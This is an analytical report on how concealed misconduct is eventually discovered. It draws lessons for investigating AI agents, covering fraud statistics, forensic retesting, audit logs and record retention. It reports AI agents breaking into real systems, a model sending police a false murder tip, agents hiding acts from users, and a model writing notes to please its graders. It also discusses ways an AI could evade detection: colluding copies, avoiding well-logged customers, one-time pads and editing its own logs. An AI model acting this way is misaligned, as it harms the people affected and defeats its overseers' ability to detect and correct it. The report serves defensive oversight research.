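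The largest gap in the records is the theft of the signing key. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and didn't have the logs or other evidence to establish how or when the hackers obtained it. Its staff drew up 46 hypotheses, including that an insider was involved or that a quantum computer had broken the encryption. They were still investigating nine months after the discovery.

In September 2023, Microsoft said publicly that the most probable explanation was that a crash in 2021 had left a copy of the key in a diagnostic file, and that the hackers had reached the file through an engineer's account. Microsoft soon realised that it had never found a diagnostic file containing the key, but it did not correct the statement until 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board.

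Microsoft still considered a similar mistake the leading hypothesis, and it may be right. The hackers had entered its corporate network in 2021 and looked for information about identity systems, but the company had no direct evidence linking that intrusion to the key. Because the logs were missing, a plausible account could stand for six months even though nobody had found the file it depended on.

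### How far the cases carry over to AI

The records that could have exposed Madoff existed throughout the SEC's later examinations, but nobody compared them properly. His customers had no right to see the data, and officials who did have that right failed to ask for the records or explained away a suspicious answer. Software could make such comparisons routine for AI agents, for example by checking every order an agent places against the supplier's accounts. But a lack of computing power did not protect Madoff, and AI agents that work for many companies could also go undetected if each company sees only its own records.

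A capable AI would probably make fewer careless mistakes than Madoff's staff. It could check a calendar before inventing a trade and keep thousands of false statements consistent. But neither ability would put 35 million shares into an account at the depository, so mismatches with outside records seem likely to remain useful for catching an AI.

However, an outside record only helps if the AI doesn't control it. Suppose copies of one model keep the books at a company, its supplier and its bank. If the copies share a preference or work together, three records that look independent may have one source. In the example with a 30% chance for each record, the chance of exposure would fall from 66% to 30%. The copies would have to coordinate or reach the same false version independently. Coordination can leave evidence, as it did when investigators at OpenAI matched agents' messages to their transcripts.

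Acting in many places also creates more chances of an accidental discovery like Freund's. If each of 22 organisations had an independent 5% chance of noticing an intruder, the chance of at least one noticing would be 1 − 0.95²², or about 68%. In the Microsoft case, one organisation's alert led to the discovery of all the known victims because Microsoft could search for the same key elsewhere. An AI developer could similarly search the transcripts of every copy of a model after one customer reported a problem.

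This advantage has limits. If all the copies behave identically and all the customers use the same monitoring software, the 22 chances of detection may amount to one. The actor may also choose its targets carefully. Microsoft believed the email hackers had restricted themselves partly to lower the risk of detection, and an AI could do the same by avoiding customers that keep detailed logs.

The speed of an act matters most when records disappear. Madoff had to keep sending statements and paying withdrawals, so he produced new evidence every month while the fraud lasted. The theft of the signing key may have taken very little time, and its consequences appeared only after any useful logs had gone. An AI that completes an act in minutes and then returns to normal work would leave investigators in a similar position, unless someone had kept its transcript. A transcript can make later discovery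 possible, as it did in August when Anthropic found the January break-in, one of the four Claude break-ins.

Finding the actor may be easier with an AI than it was with Jia Tan. If the model runs on its developer's servers, a transcript can link an act to a particular model, as it did for the false tip in Philadelphia. But if somebody runs an open-weight model on a private machine, the developer may have no transcript. Investigators could have a complete public history of what an account did and still be unable to tell whether a person or an AI was using it.

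## Old evidence examined with new methods

Investigators could have exposed Madoff with methods that existed during his fraud. In other cases, people left evidence that nobody could read until someone developed a new method.

### Olympic samples retested years later

The International Olympic Committee (IOC) stored athletes' samples from the Beijing 2008 and London 2012 Games for later retesting. The IOC's *IOC reanalysis programme* (2017) reports that laboratories ran 4,800 tests during the Beijing Games and that the IOC later selected 1,053 samples for retesting. The retests led to 65 new doping cases, five from a first round in 2009 and 60 from 2016. For London, the International Testing Agency's *Re-analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* (2022) reports 2,727 retested samples, 73 new violations and 31 withdrawn medals.

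Before most of this retesting, the Games had looked fairly clean. Wassong (2026), in *Institutionelle Entwicklungslinien der Anti-Doping-Politik des Internationalen Olympischen Komitees*, reproduces 2013 statistics that list 14 positive tests for Beijing and 11 for London, down from 23 at Athens in 2004. Sports officials presented this decline as evidence that they had contained doping. Retesting later found more than six times as many cases for London as the original tests had.

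The main improvement was in the chemistry of steroids. The body breaks steroids down into metabolites, which laboratories look for in urine. An athlete who stops taking the drug early enough can compete after the known metabolites have gone. Kolliari-Turner, Oliver and colleagues (2021), in *Doping practices in international weightlifting*, conclude that athletes had done this successfully under the tests of the day. Chemists then identified metabolites that stay in the body longer, which doubled the time some steroids can be detected. An athlete who had stopped in time to pass the old test could therefore fail the new one when the same urine sample was retested.

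On retesting, 61 weightlifters from the two Games tested positive, 34 of them medallists. Two steroids, dehydrochloromethyltestosterone and stanozolol, accounted for 58 of the 61 cases. In one men's event in London, eight competitors later tested positive, including all three medallists.

A more sensitive test also detects more traces of unintentional exposure. *Further Insights Into the Metabolism of LGD‐4033 in Human Urine* explains that athletes have challenged some findings that rest only on long-term metabolites, because a contaminated supplement or close contact with another person might also produce them. The new method can show that a substance was in the body, but not that the athlete took it on purpose.

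### Limited urine and limited time

Each retest uses up some of the sample. The International Olympic Committee therefore preferred to wait until new tests existed, or until the deadline was near, unless it had a good reason to test a particular group sooner. It also kept its testing plans secret from athletes.

The rate of cases depends on which samples are retested. By November 2017, the IOC had selected 584 London samples in its main programme and handled 44 cases from them, a rate of 7.5%. The other 2,143 or so samples in the final total account for only about 29 cases, or 1.4%. The split is approximate, since some early cases may still have been open in 2017. But it fits a programme that chose samples by risk, and it means the early rate cannot be applied to samples that laboratories never retested.

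The deadline was eight years for the London samples and is ten for samples from 2015 onwards. The World Anti-Doping Agency's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026), which takes effect in January 2027, keeps the ten-year limit. Authorities must notify the athlete, or make a reasonable attempt to, within ten years of the alleged violation, but the ruling can come later. In September 2026, a sports court disqualified the wrestler Soslan Daurov, who had finished fifteenth, over a sample from 12 August 2016, according to the International Testing Agency's *The ITA acknowledges CAS ADD decision disqualifying results of wrestler Soslan Daurov*.

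Daurov's sample was among those retested from the Rio Games. By January 2026, the International Testing Agency (2026) had counted ten positives from Rio, all from samples the laboratory had originally reported as negative. The agency announced another in March. After the limit expires, a laboratory might still detect an old violation, but sports authorities can no longer open a case.

Someone also has to act on a positive result, or a better test won't help. Kolliari-Turner and colleagues describe an independent investigation that found the weightlifting federation had not properly followed up positive tests from 21 Turkish lifters, who went on competing and winning medals.

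### The Golden State Killer

The Golden State Killer committed at least 13 murders and dozens of rapes in California in the 1970s and 1980s. Police knew about the crimes but not who had committed them. He wore a mask and gloves, which protected him against witnesses and fingerprinting. Police did not begin to use DNA to identify criminals until 1986, the year of his last known murder.

In 2001, DNA from stored evidence showed that one man had committed crimes in both northern and southern California. It did not identify him, because his profile was not in the police databases. An ordinary forensic profile covers a small number of places in the genome. It can match two samples from the same person, and sometimes match a person to a parent or sibling, but it is of little use for finding distant cousins.

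Genealogy companies test a person's DNA at several hundred thousand places. People who share an ancestor tend to share long stretches of DNA, and the number and length of these stretches indicate roughly how closely they are related. Third cousins share a little under 1% of their DNA on average. By the 2010s, many people had bought these tests and uploaded their results to GEDmatch, a public website for finding relatives.

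Investigators made a detailed DNA profile from evidence that a county had kept since a double murder in 1980. They compared it with the profiles on GEDmatch and found distant relatives of the killer. They traced the relatives' ancestors, worked forward through the descendants, and narrowed the list by sex, age and place of residence. This led them to Joseph DeAngelo, a former police officer. They collected DNA from things he had touched or thrown away, and it matched the profile. Police arrested him in April 2018, and he pleaded guilty in 2020.

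DeAngelo could be identified without uploading anything himself. A small database can expose many people who have never used it, because their relatives may be in it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a man has 200 relatives who are third cousins or closer, and each independently has a 0.5% chance of being in a database. The chance that at least one is there is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. If each relative's chance rises to 1%, it becomes about 87%.

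The technique did not exist at the time of the murders, and it depended on decisions that cousins he may never have met would make decades later. Even if he had predicted it, he could not have controlled those decisions. He could have protected himself only by leaving no biological material, because he had no way to remove it once the police had stored it.

The identification still depended on ordinary police work after the database search. New methods can also produce false leads. An earlier genealogical search, in 2017, had pointed to the wrong man, a resident of an Oregon nursing home, and investigators needed a second sample, taken directly from him, to clear him.

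### Venona and the one-time pad

During the Second World War, American cable companies gave the US Army copies of coded Soviet telegrams. *VENONA*, a Cryptologic Almanac overview from the US National Security Agency (NSA), says the army had been collecting them since 1939 but thought the system was unbreakable, so it did not seriously try to read them until February 1943.

Soviet clerks first used a codebook to turn words into groups of digits. They then added random digits from a one-time pad, a set of pages of which only the sender and receiver should have copies. The addition ignores carrying, so 8 + 3 gives 1. For example:

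message 48213 + pad 73569 = telegram 11772

Someone who has only the telegram can try all 100,000 possible pad groups, but this produces every possible message exactly once. If the pad group was 21227, for example, the message was 90555. For any message, the probability of seeing 11772 in the telegram is 1 in 100,000, so the likelihood ratio between any two messages is exactly 1. A faster computer or a cleverer method can't change that, because the telegram contains no information about which message is right.

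This holds only if the digits are truly random, the pad is at least as long as the message, nobody else obtains a copy, and nobody uses a page twice. Under pressure from the German advance on Moscow, the company that made pads for Soviet intelligence broke the last rule by producing about 35,000 duplicate pages.

Suppose a clerk uses the same pad group for another message, 30127. The telegram reads 03686. Subtracting one telegram from the other, again without carrying, removes the pad:

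11772 − 03686 = 18196 = 48213 − 30127

The analyst now has the difference between the two messages. If they guess that one message contains a common code group, they can work out the matching group in the other and check whether it makes sense.

The analysts found the first signs of reuse in October 1943. In November 1944, Genevieve Feinstein worked out that the clerks were sending some groups from the pad unencrypted, so two telegrams with the same group in the right position were probably encrypted with the same page. The historian Hatch (2022) notes that even two uses of a page did not guarantee success, and the analysts had to develop new statistical methods. They also had to reconstruct the codebook. Meredith Gardner read the first message in February 1946.

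The Cryptologic Almanac credits the project with identifying more than 200 people connected with Soviet intelligence, including some who had passed on atomic secrets. But the analysts read only about 3,000 of the many thousands of messages, and often only parts of those. doc.surf's *Venona project* says they read 1.8% of the 1942 telegrams of the NKVD (the main Soviet intelligence service), 15% of those from 1943, 49% from 1944 and 1.5% from 1945. The project worked on telegrams from all four years, so much of the variation must come from the telegrams themselves, such as how many were encrypted with reused pages.

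The NSA ended Venona in October 1980, after 37 years, because it judged that the analysts had done as much as they could and that many of the spies were dead or no longer worth pursuing. Venona shows that future investigators cannot recover everything. Where the clerks had used a page of the cipher pad only once, decades of work on the telegrams did not reveal the text, and no future work on the telegrams alone could. The content might still come out some other way, such as from a defector or a copy in a Moscow archive.

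Benson (1995) warns in the NSA's own history that a name in the decoded telegrams is not certain proof that the person worked for Soviet intelligence. The FBI also had to find other evidence for its prosecutions, because the project was too secret to mention in court.

### When later methods help

| Case | What survived | What changed | Why someone returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympic doping | Stored urine | Chemists found longer-lasting metabolites | A retesting programme with a deadline |
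| Golden State Killer | Biological material from a crime scene | Detailed DNA profiles and a public genealogy database | Unsolved murders |
| Venona | Copies of the telegrams | Analysts found and exploited reused pages | Wartime intelligence, then the search for spies |

In each case someone had kept the original material, not just a report about it. If the London laboratory had kept only its negative result from 2012 and thrown away the urine, there would have been nothing to retest.

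Things outside the actors' control also exposed them. The athletes could not know which metabolites chemists would discover, DeAngelo's cousins chose to take DNA tests, and according to Hatch, the Soviet officials who used the pads could not tell that their pages had duplicates. A Soviet clerk who followed every rule could therefore still send a readable message. These actors could not have planned for such exposure by studying the methods of their own time.

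The doping cases are the most relevant to acts that went unnoticed at the time, because the retested Olympic samples had originally passed and, in most cases, nobody had accused the athlete of anything. Police were already looking for the Golden State Killer, so the new method only had to identify him.

### Acts that no method has revealed

None of these cases shows how many stored samples still contain something undetected. A second negative result means only that the newer test found nothing. The 73 London cases would imply about 81 doped samples if that test detects 90% of them, and about 243 if it detects 30%.

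Wassong cites an anonymous survey by the discus thrower Jay Silvester, in which 68% of the track and field athletes at the 1972 Munich Olympics said they had taken anabolic steroids. Those Games had no official steroid test. The survey is weak evidence for an exact figure, but it suggests that a practice can be very common even when the record shows no positive tests.

The International Testing Agency (2026) had found no violations in samples from the Milano Cortina Winter Games by 1 April 2026, but it will store the samples for up to ten years, and later tests could still find some. The well-known successes are also a biased sample, because old cases that new methods fail to solve rarely make the news.

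### AI records that could gain

A full transcript is the closest AI equivalent of a stored urine sample, but reading it doesn't use it up, and several teams can read identical copies at once.

Saved model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it responds, could add more evidence. If investigators have the weights and the exact text that the model received, they can recompute its internal activity at each step, apart from small rounding differences. Anthropic's tool for describing that activity gave only weak evidence about whether Mythos 5 knew it was attacking a real system. A better tool might provide clearer evidence from the same run. No one knows whether such tools will ever identify a model's motives reliably, but investigators would need the weights to try them.

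The exact text a model received matters as much as its weights. The assistant OpenClaw, for example, does not save everything its model receives, so a later investigator might have the right model but be unable to give it the same input again.

Summaries are much less promising because they usually contain far less information about the act than the transcripts they came from. A future reader may notice something new in a summary's wording, but they can't recover a tool call it left out once the transcript is gone.

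Deleted data is beyond the reach of any method once every copy and every remnant has gone. Until then, better recovery tools may help.

Breaking most modern encryption would take too long with known methods, so a stored copy of an encrypted record could become readable later if someone finds a faster one. An AI agent could instead use a proper one-time pad, and its messages would then be as unreadable as the telegrams that Venona never broke. But a full transcript would probably show the agent creating or using the pad, and if the pad's digits ever appeared in a tool call or its result, the transcript would contain the key.

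## Statistics on how hidden acts come to light

The cases of Bernard Madoff, the xz backdoor and the retested athletes are known because someone eventually discovered them. People whose acts nobody discovered left no case to study, and they may have behaved differently.

Suppose employees commit 1,000 frauds, and a colleague sees something suspicious in 600 of them. If half of the witnessed frauds come to light but only 5% of the unwitnessed ones do, investigators find 300 witnessed frauds and 20 unwitnessed ones. In their files, 94% of frauds have a witness, though the true share is 60%. Someone who read only the files would wrongly conclude that fraudsters rarely act unseen, because most unwitnessed frauds never reach the files.

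### Frauds by employees

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys examiners every two years. For *Occupational Fraud 2026*, each examiner described the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025 in which someone defrauded their own employer. The ACFE received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402 of them.

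The median fraud lasted 12 months before someone detected it. A third lasted six months or less, and 5% lasted more than five years. The perpetrator made no attempt at concealment in only 11% of cases, whereas most of the AI agents in the incidents of 2026 were not hiding anything.

| How the fraud came to light | Share of cases | Median duration |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
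| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| Examination of documents | 5% | 12 months |
| Reconciliation of accounts | 5% | 8 months |
| Accident | 4% | 12 months |
| Automated monitoring of transactions | 3% | 7 months |
| External audit | 2% | 18 months |
| Surveillance | 2% | 6 months |
| Notice from the police | 2% | 24 months |
| Confession | 1% | 14 months |

Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. External auditors, who check the accounts without a specific suspicion, found very little. In Latin America and the Caribbean, 88% of the victims had their financial statements externally audited, but these audits detected none of the region's frauds. External auditors look for errors large enough to mislead investors rather than every fraud, and their audits may also deter some people from stealing.

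ACFE suggests that active methods can uncover fraud up to four times faster than passive ones. The table is consistent with this, but automated monitoring may just catch the frauds that are easy to catch early. A slow, careful fraud that the software missed would appear under the method that eventually caught it, with a long duration.

The 12-month median has errors in both directions. Examiners chose their largest cases, and losses grow with time, so small frauds that ended quickly are probably under-represented. But the survey accepted only completed investigations in which the examiner was reasonably sure who was responsible, so it leaves out unsolved frauds and those still running.

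The victims referred only 54% of these cases to the police, so court records leave out even more. Of the victims that made no referral, 35% gave fear of bad publicity as a reason.

An earlier study found a similar pattern in frauds by companies themselves. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined all reported frauds in large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees, journalists and industry regulators played a large part in detecting them. Detection did not depend mainly on investors, auditors or the SEC, who might be expected to do it. People were more likely to blow the whistle if they had access to information or could earn a reward.

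### Intruders in computer networks

The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from the security company Mandiant, covers targeted attacks that the company investigated in 2025. The median dwell time, from the start of an intrusion to its discovery, was 14 days. Victims first found evidence themselves in 52% of cases. An outside organisation told them in 34%, and the attackers did in the remaining 14%.

Attackers who announce themselves are usually demanding a ransom. In 44% of ransomware cases, the victim learned of the attack from the attacker. These intruders need to hide only until they are ready to make their demand, so they lower the median time that intrusions go undetected.

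The median time to detection was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities. These workers are the closest human parallel to an AI agent with a hidden aim, because employers give them accounts and expect them to use those accounts. But the 122-day figure covers only the workers who were caught.

The overall median dwell time rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025, largely because Mandiant handled more of these long cases. A rise can therefore be a sign of progress if investigators have started to find old intrusions they used to miss.

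Missing logs can also make recorded dwell times too short. Intrusions that used a backdoor called BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average, but many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so they can't tell how the intruder got in. An investigator without records of the beginning may date the intrusion too late.

### An estimate of the frauds nobody found

Surveys of discovered cases can't show how many acts stay hidden. To estimate that, researchers need a group that suddenly came under much closer scrutiny for reasons unrelated to how much there was to find. The collapse of the auditing firm Arthur Andersen provided one.

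When the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron broke in late 2001, its auditor, Andersen, had about a fifth of large listed US companies as clients. All of them had to find new auditors, and journalists, investors and short sellers (traders who profit when a share price falls) began to look for similar fraud among them. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted misconduct that began before the end of November 2001, too early for the extra scrutiny to have deterred it, and came to light between then and the end of 2003.

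Let F be the share of companies that committed fraud, p the normal chance of detection and q the chance of detection among former Andersen clients. Then:

share of other companies caught = F × p

share of former Andersen clients caught = F × q

Dividing the first by the second gives p/q. If the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud, q is 1 and the ratio is the normal chance of detection.

| Measure of misconduct | Cases | Estimated chance of detection |
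|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors exposed | 21 | 29% |
| Corrections to published accounts, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Securities fraud lawsuits | 63 | 47% |
| SEC enforcement releases | 59 | 52% |

The researchers' best estimate is that 33% of frauds are detected in normal times, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%, so about two-thirds go undetected. This estimate combines the first two measures because a change of auditor is most likely to expose the kind of misconduct they cover. The researchers also estimate that 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

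One of the method's two assumptions is that Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies. If they had committed 1.5 times as much fraud, the normal chance of detection would be 0.33 × 1.5, or about 50%. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. From 2004 to 2006, after most of the extra attention had passed, the two groups' rates did not differ significantly.

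The estimate also assumes that the extra scrutiny found every fraud, which is unlikely. If it found only 80% of them, the normal chance of detection falls from 33% to about 26% (0.33 × 0.8). The researchers therefore treat their figure as an upper limit on detection.

The combined estimate has weaknesses that can't be fully removed. The reported totals and ratios imply that the first measure depends on 7 cases among former Andersen clients and 14 among the rest, while the corresponding numbers for corrections are 51 and 117. The combined estimate therefore comes mainly from the corrections. A correction need not involve fraud, since a new auditor might demand one over an honest difference of judgement. The fraud cases are allegations that the companies settled out of court, so nobody proved intent.

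Still, all four measures point in the same direction. The misconduct had already happened, and the main change was that more people had a reason to examine it. For corrections to accounts, this added scrutiny roughly tripled the rate of discovery. The result supports the view that many discoverable acts stay hidden because nobody looks, but it comes from large American companies and can't be used as a detection rate for AI agents.

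### What starts an investigation

Different triggers give investigators different amounts of help.

| Trigger | Example | What the investigator learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Agents' traffic caused an outage on OpenAI's shared server | Which system to examine, and roughly when |
| Tip | Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false report | Often the exact act, and sometimes the actor |
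| Accident | Slow logins led an engineer to the xz backdoor | That something is odd, but not why |
| Routine check | An alert at the US State Department exposed the theft of email | Which record broke a rule or pattern set in advance |
| News of a similar case | OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own tests | What kind of act to look for, but not whether it happened there |

Discovering harm does not always reveal who caused it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible.

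Tips expose a large share of frauds, but they may expose a smaller share of misconduct by AI. More than half of those tips came from employees, who may overhear a remark or notice a colleague's new car. An AI agent working alone gives its human colleagues fewer such clues. Customers and vendors could still complain about a missing delivery or a strange invoice.

News from elsewhere requires no mistake by the actor at all. Andersen's former clients, for example, came under suspicion because of Enron.

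### Why searches usually need a trigger

Investigators could in principle read everything without waiting for a trigger. The obvious obstacle is volume, but false alarms are a problem even for a reader that never gets tired. Suppose an AI reads the 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's largest search and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones:

481,000,000 × 0.001 = 481,000 false alarms

A person who spent five minutes on each false alarm would need about 20 years of full-time work to dismiss them all. The four known break-ins took place in seven runs. Even if the AI recognised all seven, only about one alarm in 69,000 would be real.

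Investigators with a specific question can discard most of the records before anyone judges them, which changes the calculation. The table below applies the same invented 0.1% rate to Anthropic's actual searches, assuming that the reader of the records recognises every real case.

| Transcripts the AI judges | Number | False alarms | Runs with a break-in | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
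| The whole collection | 481 million | 481,000 | 7 | 1 in 69,000 |
| Those with signs of internet access | 9.2 million | 9,200 | 7 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Security tests in the July search | 141,006 | 141 | 6 | 1 in 25 |

A team could check the 147 alarms from the July search in a few days. OpenAI's disclosure had told Anthropic which tests to examine and what to look for. Much of a trigger's value comes from narrowing the search in this way.

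An organisation can also reduce false alarms by making the reader stricter, but then it misses more real cases. For half of the alarms from the whole collection to be real, the reader could flag only about one in 69 million innocent transcripts.

People become less careful when they expect alarms to be false. Anthropic found that its automated monitors had flagged some flawed tasks used to train its models, but staff wrongly dismissed the warnings, so the tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

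Getting permission to investigate is another obstacle. A bank won't show a customer's account to an outsider who is just curious, and a manager is unlikely to take staff off other work to investigate without a specific reason. A complaint or a loss gives them that reason.

Investigations do not always need a trigger, however. In the ACFE survey, organisations' own audits, reviews and other checks account for about 45% of detections. Some of those checks may have followed a suspicion, but many organisations run them on a schedule. Even without a suspicion, routine checks work best when the checker has a specific comparison to make, such as whether the ledger agrees with the bank statement.

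### Searching without a trigger

Using AI to read records makes it much less work to search when nobody suspects anything. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI had used AI for five months before the Hugging Face incident to monitor tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents. The system raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. This rate, at most about one alert in 20,000 runs, is far below the hypothetical rate of one in 1,000, and many of the alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system.

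OpenAI also reported that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, and some incidents that might otherwise have escaped notice. The match with employee reports is weak evidence if employees made only a few reports, because even a poor monitor can catch all of a few cases. Employees also report only what they notice, so the match is little evidence that the monitor catches acts no employee would notice.

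Anthropic's monitoring had found minor misconduct before July as well. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, which summarises Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that under 0.01% of the model's outputs included attempts to get round restrictions and under 0.0002% included clearly dishonest behaviour. In February, Anthropic noticed during training that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that did not mention one. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model was learning to please whoever scored its work, and cancelled three days of training.

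The Decoder reports that by May 2026 METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents at major AI companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some of the agents had tried to hide what they had done. Developers therefore knew of such behaviour by then, but the incidents could have come to light through user complaints as easily as through routine searches.

None of this monitoring found the Claude break-ins, even though the earliest dated from January. OpenAI's system watched coding agents, and Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts. The searches that found serious incidents in stored transcripts began after the attack on Hugging Face. Neither company had previously thought those records worth a full search. Cost alone does not explain the delay, since AI had by then made such searches affordable for both companies.

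Since July, continuous monitoring has found at least one serious incident without outside help. OpenAI's own monitoring of models in training raised the alarm that let the company warn New South Wales within 48 hours. This notice came close to real time, not from a reconstruction of old records.

The false tip to the Philadelphia police may have been reconstructed without a specific trigger, if a routine check found it. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) quotes a US regulator's description of a "late September discovery" of several incidents on government and other systems. Finding several incidents at about the same time would fit a broad review of stored transcripts. Even then, the July incidents would have contributed, because they had led Anthropic to widen its routine checks.

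## Which records are kept and who may examine them

Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts because it had kept them. An investigator at another organisation may find much less. Srikumar and Nguyen observe that companies tend to decide what to monitor based on their engineering budgets rather than on how much harm an agent could do.

### What an investigator needs

Ezell and colleagues list the records that would help explain an agent's failure. The activity log should contain the developer's and user's instructions, outside material such as web pages, the model's reasoning, and its answers and actions, all timestamped. It should also cover the scaffolding, because a faulty filter can cause a failure that doesn't appear in the model's log. Investigators also need the model's exact version and settings, and a list of recent changes to it. For each tool, they need to know how the agent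 got access, what errors occurred, and what state the tool was in before and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping cart.

Ezell and colleagues illustrate the need with EchoLeak, a weakness in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public information was enough to establish that Copilot's filters had failed, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a user's request or had recognised it as malicious and obeyed anyway. The model's reasoning, which was not public, might have helped to settle that.

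*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines two measures of a log's completeness. The action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Record fidelity is the share of necessary details kept for each recorded action. Suppose an agent makes ten payments and the log includes nine. To reconstruct a payment, an investigator needs five details: the time, tool, amount, recipient and approval. If the log keeps only the time and tool, coverage is 90% but fidelity is 40%, and the investigator can't reconstruct any of the payments.

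Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a detail the log never records, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent followed the rule. For example, if payments over 1,000 need approval and the log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from it whether a payment was approved, however many entries it has.

A log that records only successful actions can also mislead. In another of their examples, a policy check blocks the first version of an agent's email, a person approves the second, and the agent sends it. If the log contains only the final email, an investigator can't tell whether the agent sent it normally or rewrote it to get past the check.

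### What existing systems record

Nian and colleagues compared published methods for testing, monitoring and auditing AI systems, and found that none covered everything an audit needs. The methods often left out retries, approvals and handovers between agents. Only two had any way to reveal tampering with the records.

They also cite a scan of six prominent open-source agent projects, which found 617 security weaknesses, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted unchecked input from the model. This is only indirect evidence about logs, since a program with such a weakness might still record its actions well. The researchers did not measure coverage or fidelity in any deployed system. They developed the scanner themselves and examined no commercial products, which may keep better records internally.

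They have more direct evidence that better logging is practical. Aegis, a program by some of the same researchers, checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed record of it. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

Recovering the facts without logs is much harder. Another of the group's methods puts a hidden statistical signal into each agent's text so that an auditor can later identify which agent wrote it. It attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly in the main tests, but only about 22% to 24% when the researchers removed every agent's identity. Even perfect attribution would show only which agent wrote a passage, not which tool calls it made. The method also works only if someone added the signal in advance.

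### How long the records last

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires some logging for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that supply the systems, to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 places a similar duty on deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

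The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products. So an investigator can't assume a company had these duties in 2026.

The duties are also narrower than an investigator would want. Article 12 requires a record of events relevant to risks and to monitoring the system, but the record need not include the model's reasoning or a full transcript. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, so it would not have guaranteed records of the internal tests behind most of the AI incidents of 2026.

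Outside these rules, retention depends largely on contracts and company policy. According to Ezell and colleagues, in May 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some approved customers agreements to store nothing unless the law required it. The customer might still have its own logs, but the provider could not search its own records for an act it learned about later.

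The next table compares these periods with how long it took to discover some of the acts described earlier. The comparison is hypothetical, because Anthropic kept the transcripts of its own tests for longer than 30 days.

| Retention period | Philadelphia tip, found after 72 days | January break-in, found after 6 to 8 months | Median employee fraud, detected after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Lost | Lost | Only the last month remains |
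| Six months | Available | Probably lost | Only the second half remains |
| Two years | Available | Available | Available |

Anthropic's two-year retention period applied only after it had detected a violation. Records of an act that nobody noticed would normally be kept for 30 days, so an actor that went unnoticed at the time could also escape later investigation. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping records longer whenever an agent does risky work, such as handling purchases, even if nobody has reported a problem.

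Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company manages serious risks. In April 2026 the company noted on the policy's page (Anthropic, 2023) that it had completed an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. The note does not include the report's conclusions.

### Eleven months of unrecorded warnings

A wrong setting can prevent a record from being made. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that detect and block requests for help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use switched off both the blocking and the recording of flagged traffic on the platforms where contractors test and rate Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

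The raw transcripts survived, so Anthropic could search them afterwards. Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers from a model. Staff read the remaining 62 transcripts and a random 30 from the red-teaming group, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

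The red-teaming transcripts deserve a closer check than a random sample of 30. Anthropic acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its contractors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough for misuse. Dangerous questions would have looked routine coming from a red-teamer. If 19 of the 378 transcripts, or 5%, had contained real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about 20% of the time.

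Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but says that finding it makes it more likely that other unknown gaps exist. Its February risk report did not cover these platforms. The company has since raised its assessment of the risk as of February from very low to low.

One of Anthropic's goals is to keep logs of all critical AI development in one place and have AI analyse them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi judges that the company is not close to achieving all of its goals of this kind. The episode suggests that such a project is difficult partly because staff have to discover which activities are missing from the logs before they can add them.

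### Custody and tamper-evident logs

A clean log is weak evidence of innocence if the agent could have edited it. If misconduct leaves an incriminating entry 95% of the time and an honest agent's log is always clean, a clean log is 20 times as probable from an honest agent as from a guilty one (1/0.05). But if a guilty agent can edit the log and removes the entry in 60% of cases, its log looks clean 62% of the time (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.6). The likelihood ratio then falls from 20 to about 1.6 (1/0.62), far below the threshold of 8 for strong evidence.

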